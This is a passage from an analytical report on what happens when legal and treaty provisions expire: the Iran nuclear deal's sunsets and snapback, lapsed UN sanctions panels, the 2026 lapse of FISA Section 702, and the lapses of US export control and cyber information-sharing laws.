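| January 2026 | Limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2031 | Limits on enrichment (3.67 percent) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kg) |
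| January 2036 | Continuous monitoring of centrifuge production |
| January 2041 | Continuous monitoring of uranium mines and mills |

A few obligations had no end date, including Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons and a ban on certain work that would help design them.

The dates differ partly because the negotiators bargained over each item separately. Iran, Russia and China wanted the arms embargo and the missile restrictions to end at once. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kerry*, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that the three countries had a good argument, because the Council had imposed these measures to push Iran into a nuclear deal, and Iran had now made one. He presented it as a victory that the United States had obtained five and eight years. Iran also wanted a short deal on enrichment. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, noted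 reports that Iran would accept restrictions and special monitoring for no more than three to five years, but it ended up with limits of ten to fifteen years.

Inspections were also scheduled to outlast the main enrichment limits, by five years at the centrifuge factories and ten at the uranium mines, so that Iran would have trouble supplying a secret enrichment plant during that time. It could still lawfully expand its declared plants.

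In October 2023, Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, a permanent agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and in exchange the United States and the European Union were to end more of their own sanctions. Neither side did its part, because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and Iran had been breaching it since 2019. The UN missile restrictions still lapsed on schedule because their expiry did not depend on those steps. Valerie Lincy, who runs a research group on nuclear arms control, told The Iran Primer that she expected little immediate effect because Iran had long flouted the restrictions. She was more worried about the signal the lapse would send.

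### Did the dates open a legal path to the bomb?

Before the deal was finished, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the best-known case against its end dates. In March 2015 he told the US Congress that a decade was "a blink of an eye in the life of a nation" and that the deal would "pave Iran's path to the bomb". He wanted the restrictions to last until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening Israel. At a US House of Representatives hearing later that year, a critic objected that Iran could develop an industrial-scale programme once the deal began to expire.

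Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, defended the end dates in Brookings' *False flag*. He argued that Iran would not accept "second-class" status under the NPT forever, so insisting on permanent limits would end the talks. The idea also predated Barack Obama's presidency, since the 2006 offer to Iran from George W. Bush's administration and its partners already provided for a review of the restrictions. Nephew thought Netanyahu's conditions amounted to demanding a promise of regime change. After the limits ended, the NPT would still forbid Iran to build a weapon, inspectors would still have wide access, and other countries could respond to a violation, with force if necessary.

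In *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny*, Davenport (2017) called it misleading to speak as though the whole deal would end on one day, because it had permanent provisions and long monitoring periods. Critics often spoke this way, including Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, who said in 2017 that one could "almost set the countdown clock". Davenport did acknowledge that when the enrichment limits ended, Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, would fall below the twelve months the deal was designed to ensure.

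The critics were therefore largely right that Iran could legally have become able to make a weapon quickly, though they were wrong that it could legally have made one. Its permanent promises would have remained, but other countries would have had less time to act if Iran broke them.

During the earlier interim talks, the Washington Institute had proposed that restrictions end when Iran's behaviour justified it rather than on a set date. Under the final deal, some restrictions could end early if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, but a bad record could not postpone any of the end dates. To stop restrictions from expiring on schedule, another party would have to invoke snapback, which put the whole deal at risk.

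The enrichment limits failed before they were due to expire, so we don't know what effect their expiry would have had. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, he named the end dates among his reasons. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, ten years before it would have been allowed to exceed 3.67 percent. The end dates damaged the deal long before most of them arrived, because they gave its opponents a reason to abandon it early.

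### How snapback works

Once the Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to reimpose them. Snapback solved this problem for the Western governments. Under this procedure, the sanctions return automatically unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted, which any Western permanent member can veto.

The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reprints the rules for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Any country in the deal can start the process by notifying the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the resolution fails, six older resolutions apply again from midnight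 Greenwich time after the thirtieth day. The country that complained can stop the process by reporting that the problem has been resolved.

A single permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted. The restored resolutions have no end date, so the same country can then veto their removal. Resolution 2231 also includes a rule that resembles a savings clause. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies lawfully signed while the sanctions were lifted.

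Snapback also cancels the expiry clause. Paragraph 8 of the resolution ended all its provisions ten years after the deal's adoption, but under paragraph 9 this would not happen if the old sanctions had returned by then. The Council would either permanently end its consideration of Iran's nuclear program or return to sanctions with no end date.

Using snapback was risky because Iran had said it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop observing the deal. It was therefore more useful as a threat than as a way to correct a small violation.

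The United States was the first to try snapback, the automatic procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. In August 2020, with the arms embargo about to lapse, it proposed the ordinary resolution needed to extend it, but only the Dominican Republic supported the proposal. The Trump administration then claimed to have triggered snapback, although it had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Most of the Council, including Britain, France and Germany, replied that a country outside the deal could not do so. The embargo lapsed in October and no sanctions returned, because even an automatic procedure depended on other governments accepting that it had been validly started.

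### Use it or lose it

Snapback itself would end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Because the procedure took 30 days, Britain, France and Germany had to begin it by mid-September or lose the power permanently. Russia was also due to preside over the Council in October.

By then Iran had a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors had been unable to check it since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. The three European governments offered to postpone the deadline by six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for the stock and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not meet these conditions, and the three governments notified the Council on 28 August.

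On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on resuming inspections. Its foreign minister later said he had also reached an understanding with his French counterpart, which American pressure then undid. The Europeans did not think Iran had done enough. On 19 September the Council rejected the resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted (Global Issues, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The proposal fell five votes short, so no Western country needed to use its veto.

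The deadline put pressure on Iran, which signed the Cairo agreement less than two weeks after the Europeans' notification, but it put more pressure on the Europeans. They had held off using snapback for the six years that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits, and now they would lose it if they waited any longer. They used it, the talks collapsed, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. An end date on an enforcement power can thus lead governments to carry out a threat they would rather have kept in reserve.

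### Expired or permanent?

Governments disagree about whether Resolution 2231 on Iran expired, whereas everyone agreed that New START had ended. Britain, France and Germany hold that the snapback restored the six earlier resolutions at midnight on 27 September 2025 and cancelled the October end date. Iran, Russia and China hold that the snapback was invalid, so Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and UN sanctions ended permanently.

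Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out their three objections. First, they say the Europeans did not negotiate in good faith, since they carried on after the Cairo agreement. Second, the deal's dispute procedure requires a complaint to pass through a joint commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board before anyone can take it to the Council. The Europeans began this procedure in 2020 but never completed it. Third, they argue that countries which failed to deliver the promised economic benefits cannot claim rights under the same deal.

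The objection about procedure has the most substance, and it is awkward for the Europeans because they had used the same argument against Iran when it cut back its own compliance without completing the procedure. The deal is annexed to Resolution 2231, which gives Iran a reason to read the two together. But the resolution's wording favours the Europeans, because it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures, while the paragraph on snapback requires just a notification and a failed vote. The third objection is weaker because it rests on the "clean hands" doctrine, of which the International Court of Justice has been wary.

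No court has decided the matter. In practice each government applies the sanctions or ignores them according to its own view of the law.

### Sanctions without monitors

The dispute continued through 2026. In December 2025 Russia and China had told the Council that it no longer had any mandate to discuss Iran's nuclear programme, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*. Dawn's *US clashes with Russia and China at UN over Iran* (2026) reports that they tried to block such a discussion in March 2026, but the Council overruled them by 11 votes to 2. Russia and China could not veto that decision because it was procedural.

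Russia and China had more success against the bodies that oversee the sanctions. Snapback had revived a sanctions committee of all the Council's members, which decides by consensus. According to Sedehi, any member can block a decision by objecting within ten days, and the committee cannot even adopt an agenda without consensus. Russia and China can therefore keep it from adding names to the sanctions list or addressing violations. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported in September that the committee still had no chair.

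Snapback had also revived a panel of independent experts to investigate violations. The UN secretary-general proposed members, but the Council never approved them. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that appointments need consensus, so the panel spent a year without experts.

The UN experts' mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026, and this time a failed vote would end the measure instead of restoring it. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend it by a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the American delegate said the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia,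 said the proposal had no legal basis because the snapback had been illegal.

Two weeks later the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and bound every member state. *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel of* (2026) also records her admission that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder. In 2015 the drafters had protected the sanctions from a Russian or Chinese veto, but not the appointment of experts or the renewal of the panel, which still followed the old rules when the sanctions returned.

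### Syria: 29 months to the next findings

The Council had already lost two monitoring bodies in this way. The first investigated chemical attacks in Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban, could send a mission to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but the mission had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It gave the investigators a one-year mandate and later renewed it for another year.

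The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard gas. In October 2017 they were about to report on Khan Shaykhun, a town where sarin had killed more than 80 people that April. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal two days before the report came out, which found the Syrian government responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and proposed an extension on condition that they set aside this finding and investigate again. Few members supported that. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American proposal for another year. The next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for 30 more days, and the mandate lapsed.

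Both sides had proposed continuing the investigation, but on different terms. Because the investigation had to be renewed, Russia could demand new terms when the investigators' findings had become inconvenient, and it preferred no investigation to the existing one.

The replacement came from the OPCW, where Russia had no veto and a two-thirds majority was enough. In June 2018, seven months after the lapse, its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify attackers in Syria. The new team did not begin work until June 2019 and published its first findings in April 2020, almost 29 months after the old mandate ended.

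During the gap, in April 2018, a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma killed 43 people. No international body then had a mandate to identify who was responsible. The United States, Britain and France relied on their own intelligence to blame the Syrian government, and bombed Syrian sites a week later. The OPCW team reached the same conclusion in January 2023. A prompt report would have given other governments better evidence than the claims of the three countries that carried out the bombing. It might not have changed the response, however, since in February 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions based on the joint investigation's work.

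After the lapse, Syria was still bound by the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and the OPCW's mission could still establish that an attack had happened.

### North Korea: the sanctions outlive the panel

The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 because of its nuclear weapons programme, and they have no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to report on violations, and it had to renew the panel's mandate every year. It did so until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed another year's renewal, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. The panel stopped work at the end of April.

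The panel's last report, more than 600 pages long, confirmed several Russian violations of the sanctions, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026). Russia called the panel a tool of Western governments. It had also wanted the sanctions to require renewal every year, which would have given it the power to end them as well. In August 2023, Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the Council's sanctions on Mali, and both the sanctions and the experts' monitoring of them ended within days.

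If the Security Council did not act, the prohibitions on North Korea stayed in force but the monitoring of them ended. All countries were still legally barred from trading arms with North Korea, yet Russia was importing North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. A compute treaty could end up in the same position if its inspectors' mandate were the only part that needed renewal.

In October 2024, less than six months after the panel closed, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced their own monitoring team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, the subject Russia had most reason to keep out of UN documents. The veto therefore delayed the reporting by about a year but did not stop it.

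The new team can use intelligence from its member governments, but it does not report to the Council and has no UN mandate to request information from other countries. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which slowed its work and led to disputes over its reports, but made its findings harder to dismiss as one side's case. The new team's eleven member governments are the United States and its allies or close partners.

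Western governments are now considering the same remedy for Iran. France said after the September veto that it would study how to ensure that countries enforce the sanctions, and Washington wants a new monitoring body, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Such a body could track arms shipments and front companies from outside Iran, but it could not enter the country's nuclear sites to look for the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent that the IAEA has been unable to verify since June 2025.

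## Section 702: a surveillance law that lapsed while the surveillance went on

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress had postponed its end date twice that spring. Intelligence agencies kept collecting communications under it because a savings clause keeps existing approvals valid until they run out. The current approval reportedly runs until March 2027.

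### What the law allows

Section 702, which dates from 2008, lets the agencies obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a warrant for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, explains the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, which sets rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these rules but not the individual targets, and can approve surveillance under them for up to a year. The government then sends companies binding orders to help, called directives. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

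When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can search the collected data for Americans' communications, usually without a warrant. Most of the argument over renewal concerns these searches. Civil liberties advocates in both parties want Congress to require a warrant for them. The government answers that Section 702 is too valuable to put at risk, since more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

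Unlike the end of New START, which removed limits on two governments, the end of Section 702 takes a power away from one. Supporters of the surveillance therefore need Congress to act, because inaction favors their opponents.

### Three deadlines in eight weeks

The law was first due to expire on 20 April 2026. These were the main votes.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five-year renewal with changes | House rejected it, 200–220 |
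| 17 April | 18-month extension without changes | House rejected it, 197–228 |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Senate passed it by voice vote |
| 29 April | Three-year renewal with changes | House passed it, 235–191 |
| 30 April | Extension to 12 June | Senate passed it unanimously; House passed it, 261–111 |
| 5 June | Motion to advance an extension | Senate rejected it, 47–52 |
| 11 June | Extension to 2 July | House rejected it, 198–218 |

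President Donald Trump wanted the 18-month extension. The Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* reports that 20 Republicans voted against it shortly after 2 a.m., when the party could lose only two of its votes and still pass it. Some holdouts wanted a warrant requirement. Another, Anna Paulina Luna, would not support renewal without the SAVE America Act, Trump's unrelated bill on voter identification and elections.

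To win over the holdouts, Republican leaders in the House attached a second unrelated measure to the three-year bill, a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. NPR's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) explains that this doomed the bill in the Senate. The bill would have required a lawyer's approval and a written justification for searches of Americans' information, and set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse. The Senate sent back a six-week extension instead and left for a recess, so the House had to accept it or let the law lapse that night.

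By early June the two parties had a compromise for a three-year renewal, according to CBS News. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to extend the law while Pulte was due to take over, citing his lack of intelligence experience and his investigations of the president's perceived enemies. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, replied that they could have no objection to a one-week extension, because Pulte would not start until 19 June. He complained that Senate Democrats blocked both that and a three-week extension (Senate Republican Leader, 2026).

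On 11 June the House rejected the last proposed extension, which needed a two-thirds majority under the fast procedure the leaders had chosen. Nineteen Republicans and nearly all Democrats voted against it. Later that day Trump named a more acceptable candidate for permanent director, the prosecutor Jay Clayton, but kept Pulte as the interim choice. Both chambers then left Washington, and the law lapsed the next night.

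### After the lapse

Five days later Trump made renewal harder by announcing that he would not approve it without the SAVE America Act. He also delayed Clayton's confirmation. When the Senate Intelligence Committee heard from Clayton in July, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called his performance "abysmal".

The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and the new members take their seats in January. Also in November, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan by the Republican senator Mike Rounds to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, also want a renewal before the new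 Congress meets. Ron Wyden, another Democrat, opposes renewal without major reforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations have urged negotiators to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, where it would get little debate.

As of 18 November the negotiators had not settled whether to include it, and in early December the law was still lapsed.

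### How the savings clause works

The lapse removed all of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains Section 702. But Congress provided in 2008 that any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document. The clause covers the court's approval and the directives to companies. Title VII still applies to both, so the limits on FBI searches remain in force and the court keeps its oversight powers.

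The savings clause also preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits. Federal law lets customers sue a company that improperly discloses their communications, but Section 702 protects a company that discloses them under a directive. If that protection had ended with the statute, a company that obeyed a directive might have faced such suits. Companies can still challenge directives before the surveillance court, and the government can still ask the court to enforce them. The court can punish a company that disobeys.

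How long the clause protects the surveillance depends on when the court last approved it. The order is secret, but the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates it to 17 March 2026, about a month before the first deadline. When the law lapsed in June, the approval had nine months left. The court had also renewed its approval two weeks before the previous deadline, in April 2024. If the government always obtains a new approval shortly before the law is due to expire, the surveillance can continue for almost a year after that date.

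It is still unclear whether the clause lets agencies add new targets under an approval that predates the lapse (Defense One, 2026). The design of the law suggests they can, since the court approves procedures and never sees a list of targets. If they could not, the collection would lose value every month as targets changed phones and accounts and new suspects appeared.

### The precedent of 2008

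Section 702 replaced a temporary law, the Protect America Act of 2007, which lapsed in early 2008 before Congress had agreed on a successor. The 2007 act also had a savings clause that kept directives in effect until they expired. Yahoo had refused to comply with a directive issued before the lapse, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it.

The court had to decide whether it could still enforce the directive under a statute that had expired. It ruled against Yahoo, holding that the savings clause preserved both the directive and the court's own jurisdiction, including its power to enforce. A higher court upheld the decision but did not discuss jurisdiction.

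The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, adds that Congress strengthened the savings clause after the Yahoo case. As some lawmakers pointed out in 2026, nobody had tested whether surveillance under Section 702 could continue on the court's approval alone. But the 2008 ruling dealt with very similar wording, and the current text is, if anything, more explicit.

### What would replace it in March 2027

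If Congress does nothing before the approval expires, the government will generally have to use Title I of FISA, the older procedure for individual targets. For each target, an official must submit a sworn application, approved by the attorney general, that explains why the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court must then find probable cause that this is true. To cover 350,000 targets once a year, the government would have to file about 960 applications a day. Many of the targets would presumably not qualify, because Section 702 never required the government to show that they were foreign powers or their agents.

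The president can authorise some surveillance without a court order for up to a year, but mainly of communications channels used only by foreign powers. In June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to look for other methods and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. Trump suggested that he might extend the programme by such an order. PBS News' *Surveillance program set to expire as Congress rejects FISA extension* cast doubt on whether this would be legal and whether private companies would accept it. A company that relied on the order would lack the protection from lawsuits that Section 702 gave it.

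### Did the lapse do harm?

Officials had reason to worry that companies would stop complying. In April 2024, with the law about to expire, two large communications providers told the government they would stop, the Press Herald reported. Congress renewed the law before it became clear whether they would. Grayer, Perez and Lyngaas report in *US intel officials scramble to keep surveillance law running* that some carriers gave a similar private warning in April 2026 because they feared liability for handing over data under an expired law. One former official predicted that the United States would "go blind for a while" during a tense ceasefire with Iran.

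The leaders of the intelligence committees repeated the warning. Warner called reliance on the companies "a high-risk proposition". Himes said that if the programme stopped and a bomb exploded in Grand Central three months later, he would have very little doubt about the cause.

Civil liberties groups replied that the companies had no choice but to keep complying. The Brennan Center argued that companies that complied were immune from lawsuits, while any that stopped would face fines of $250,000 a day or more and would probably lose in court, as Yahoo had. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right Republicans, agreed and called it "nonsense" that company lawsuits could suspend the collection. The government had taken much the same view of the law in 2024, when it told the two providers that their directives would outlast the statute.

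The stronger worry was delay. If a company refused, the court would typically have up to 30 days to rule, and the agencies could miss something in the meantime. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency, thought some companies might insist on a court order or respond slowly. But in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* he said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk". He complained that Congress had accepted a risk it could have reduced to zero.

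The evidence since June favours the civil liberties groups. On 17 June, Warner said that telecommunications companies were "so far" still cooperating (Reilly and Tiron, 2026, *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse*). The Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse* found the same later in the summer. No company is publicly known to have refused. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, described the threat level as the highest ever, but that does not show that the agencies had lost any intelligence.

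This evidence is limited because it concerns phone companies more than email and cloud providers, and because a dispute before a secret court might not become public for years. The carriers' warnings in April suggest that their lawyers found the savings clause less reassuring than the Brennan Center did. Still, if a major provider had stopped cooperating, the officials who wanted the law back would have had a strong reason to tell Congress.

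### What the earlier deadlines produced

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 without significant changes, and again in January 2018 with a narrow reform. In criminal investigations unrelated to national security, the FBI now needed a court order to read what its searches found about an American.

The law was next due to expire at the end of 2023. Two House committees had produced rival bills, but House leaders pulled both from the schedule. Congress then used the defence bill to postpone the deadline to April 2024. According to EFF, Congress did so despite all the reported abuses of the programme. Himes and Warner would be using the same shortcut if they restored the law through the defence bill in 2026.

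In April 2024 a House amendment to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans failed on a tie, 212 to 212. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) describes the reforms in the bill that Congress did pass. An FBI supervisor or lawyer now had to approve searches for Americans in advance, political appointees could not approve them, and the FBI could no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. The law would also expire after only two years.

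It is hard to tell how much these reforms achieved. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but the 2024 law partly wrote existing FBI procedures into statute, so the deadline explains only part of the drop. Jamie Raskin, a senior House Democrat who had previously supported renewal, wrote in March 2026 that the Trump administration had badly eroded the 2024 safeguards.

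The same deadline also led to the 2024 law, which widened the programme's scope so much that even some former Justice Department officials objected. Warner promised to correct this in a later bill, but once the law had been renewed, supporters of the surveillance no longer needed anything from its critics. The Cato Institute's *Nonexistent FISA Fix* reports that the supporters defeated his attempt.

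The deadlines forced Congress to vote on the programme and sometimes produced modest restrictions. But because so many legislators thought the law had to pass, they also used it to pursue other aims. In 2026 these concerned a digital currency, an election law and the choice of an intelligence chief, none of which had much to do with how the agencies search Americans' messages.

### Did the savings clause remove the pressure to agree?

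In April, supporters of the 18-month extension warned that if the law lapsed and the surveillance continued on the court's approval, lawmakers might no longer feel pressure to act. That is roughly what happened. A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that neither chamber seemed in a hurry. The House was waiting for the Senate, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not discussed the matter with the White House since the law expired. One Republican, Derrick Van Orden, called the programme "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Another told the Washington Examiner that the companies' continued cooperation made long-term renewal very difficult.

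The savings clause does not explain the lapse. The court had approved the surveillance in March, so the clause offered much the same protection at both April deadlines, but Congress extended the law each time. The new factor in June was Pulte's selection. The clause made it easier for Democrats to refuse an extension over him, because they could tell voters that the surveillance would go on anyway.

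The clause had more influence after 12 June, because it postponed until March most of the losses that would have pushed both sides towards a deal. The government continued to receive intelligence. The reformers did not get their warrant requirement, but they no longer had to choose between accepting an unchanged law and being blamed for a gap in intelligence.

Delay now favors the reformers. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform. Himes wants to finish in December because he expects "a very different 702" to pass in the first quarter of 2027 if Congress waits. The court's approval runs out that quarter, so he evidently thinks Congress will act once the surveillance is about to stop. If he is right, the savings clause will have moved the effective deadline from June to March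 and given the reformers a friendlier Congress to bargain with.

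## Export controls and cyber information sharing: laws that lapsed and were patched

When Section 702 lapsed, a clause in the law itself kept the surveillance going. After the main US law on exporting sensitive technology lapsed in 1994, presidents had to declare a national emergency to keep its rules in force for most of the next 24 years. In 2020 Congress let a surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, end for good. Since 2025 it has renewed a law on sharing information about cyberattacks for short periods at a time.

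### An emergency that Congress had planned for

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licences for exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress had controlled such exports through temporary laws since 1949. In 1977 a House committee declined to make the controls permanent because it felt such important legislation "should be periodically reviewed". The same committee explained how the regulations could continue if Congress missed a renewal deadline, as Rogers (2003) recounts in her opinion for a federal appeals court in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*. The president could declare the lapse a national emergency and keep the regulations in effect under the new International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict many foreign transactions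 during an emergency.

By January 2003, Congress had let the 1979 act lapse six times, for periods of five days to six years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the controls stayed in force under emergency powers from 1994 to 2018, except for a few months in 2000 and 2001 when Congress had revived the act.

When Congress failed to renew the act in August 1994, Bill Clinton declared an emergency, stating that its expiry posed "an unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy and economy. George W. Bush signed a similar order on 17 August 2001, three days before the revived act expired, so the rules applied without a break.

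Such an emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, so the patch had its own expiry clause. But the president could extend it alone by publishing a notice. In March 2018 Wolf (2018), a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the regulations still rested on Bush's 2001 order and these annual notices. Presidents also sent Congress regular reports. One of them, *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* (Bush 2003), described a policy of following the lapsed act "insofar as appropriate". None of this required Congress to vote, so it did not produce the periodic review that the House committee had wanted.

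### What was weaker under the patch

The emergency law gave the Commerce Department less power to enforce the rules. In the 1990s its civil and criminal penalties were substantially lower than those in the lapsed act, and officials worried that companies would treat them as a cost of doing business. The department's investigators also lost their own authority to make arrests, execute search warrants and carry firearms, and had to become special deputy US marshals to do so. Congress raised the emergency law's penalties in 2007, which dealt with part of the problem.

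The patch also left doubt about which court could hear an appeal. In 2009 the department fined Micei International, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods, $126,000 over transactions in 2003 and barred it from exporting for five years. The department told Micei it could appeal directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, as the 1979 act provided. Neither side questioned this until the judges did. Griffith (2010), writing for the court in *Micei International v. Department of Commerce*, explained that the court's power to hear such appeals had expired with the act. The emergency law might well let a president keep many of the export rules in force, but it did not let him give a court jurisdiction. A general savings clause in federal law did not preserve this jurisdiction, because it covers only violations committed before a law expires.

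Micei could still go to a lower court, so it lost time through the mistake but kept its right to appeal. Even so, almost nine years after the latest lapse, the department was still running the export system under emergency powers and still sending companies to the wrong court.

The secrecy of licence applications was in more serious doubt. Exporters tell the department what they want to sell, to whom and at what price, and the 1979 act kept this information confidential. In 1999, while the act was not in force, the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, asked for the records of applications to export to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The department released only totals. American freedom of information law let it withhold the details if a statute required secrecy, and the group argued that an expired statute could not require it.

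The appeals court sided with the department in 2003, two to one. Rogers called the group's approach "attractive in its simplicity" but thought it ignored the wider system. Congress had protected the data in every version of the export law and knew that presidents extended that protection during lapses.

A federal district court in California later reached the opposite result in a case about exports of surveillance technology. Rumold and Lynch (2014) defended that ruling on appeal for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee*, arguing that more than a decade of inaction by Congress set the case apart from the earlier ones. Exporters therefore faced courts that disagreed about whether their licence data was secret.

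These weaknesses help explain why Congress revived the act in November 2000. The bill's official purpose was to increase penalties, and Representative Benjamin Gilman told the House that the department was fighting two lawsuits over licensing information. Congress moved the expiry date from August 1994 to August 2001, as if the act had never lapsed. The new date was nine months away, and Congress let the act lapse again.

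### The permanent law and AI chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, passed as part of the annual defence bill, replaced the 1979 act and has no expiry date. Wolf called the bill the first real push for permanent authority since 2001. No deadline forced Congress to pass it, since the old act had lapsed 17 years earlier and the patch was working tolerably well. Legislators were worried about China. Edward Royce, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill would close gaps that could let artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors reach "potential adversaries such as Beijing".

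The new act kept the existing regulations in force until the department changed them. It gave investigators their own powers to make arrests, execute warrants and carry firearms, and authorized undercover operations and wiretaps. The maximum civil penalty rose from $250,000 to the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The Department of Commerce (2026) now puts the fixed amount at about $374,000, and has complained to Congress that its resources cannot keep up with increasingly complex smuggling networks.

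Under the 1979 act, controls imposed for foreign policy reasons had to be renewed every year, and the administration had to explain to Congress how they would serve that policy. The 2018 act made export control authority permanent but dropped this requirement.

The act is now the legal basis for US controls on AI chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department used it to relax the rules on selling Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best AI chip, to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the department used to presume it would deny a licence. It now considers each application separately, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. The authority to control chips no longer expires, but an administration can still loosen a particular control whenever it chooses.

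### The cyber law: two lapses and another deadline

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to voluntarily share signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique, with the government and with one another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the act protects companies from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the shared information from public disclosure. If the act lapses, companies can still share, but they need another legal basis and lose the act's protection.

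CISA 2015, the cyber information-sharing law, had a ten-year term and has lapsed twice. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, gives the dates of both lapses. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the latest extension.

| Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|
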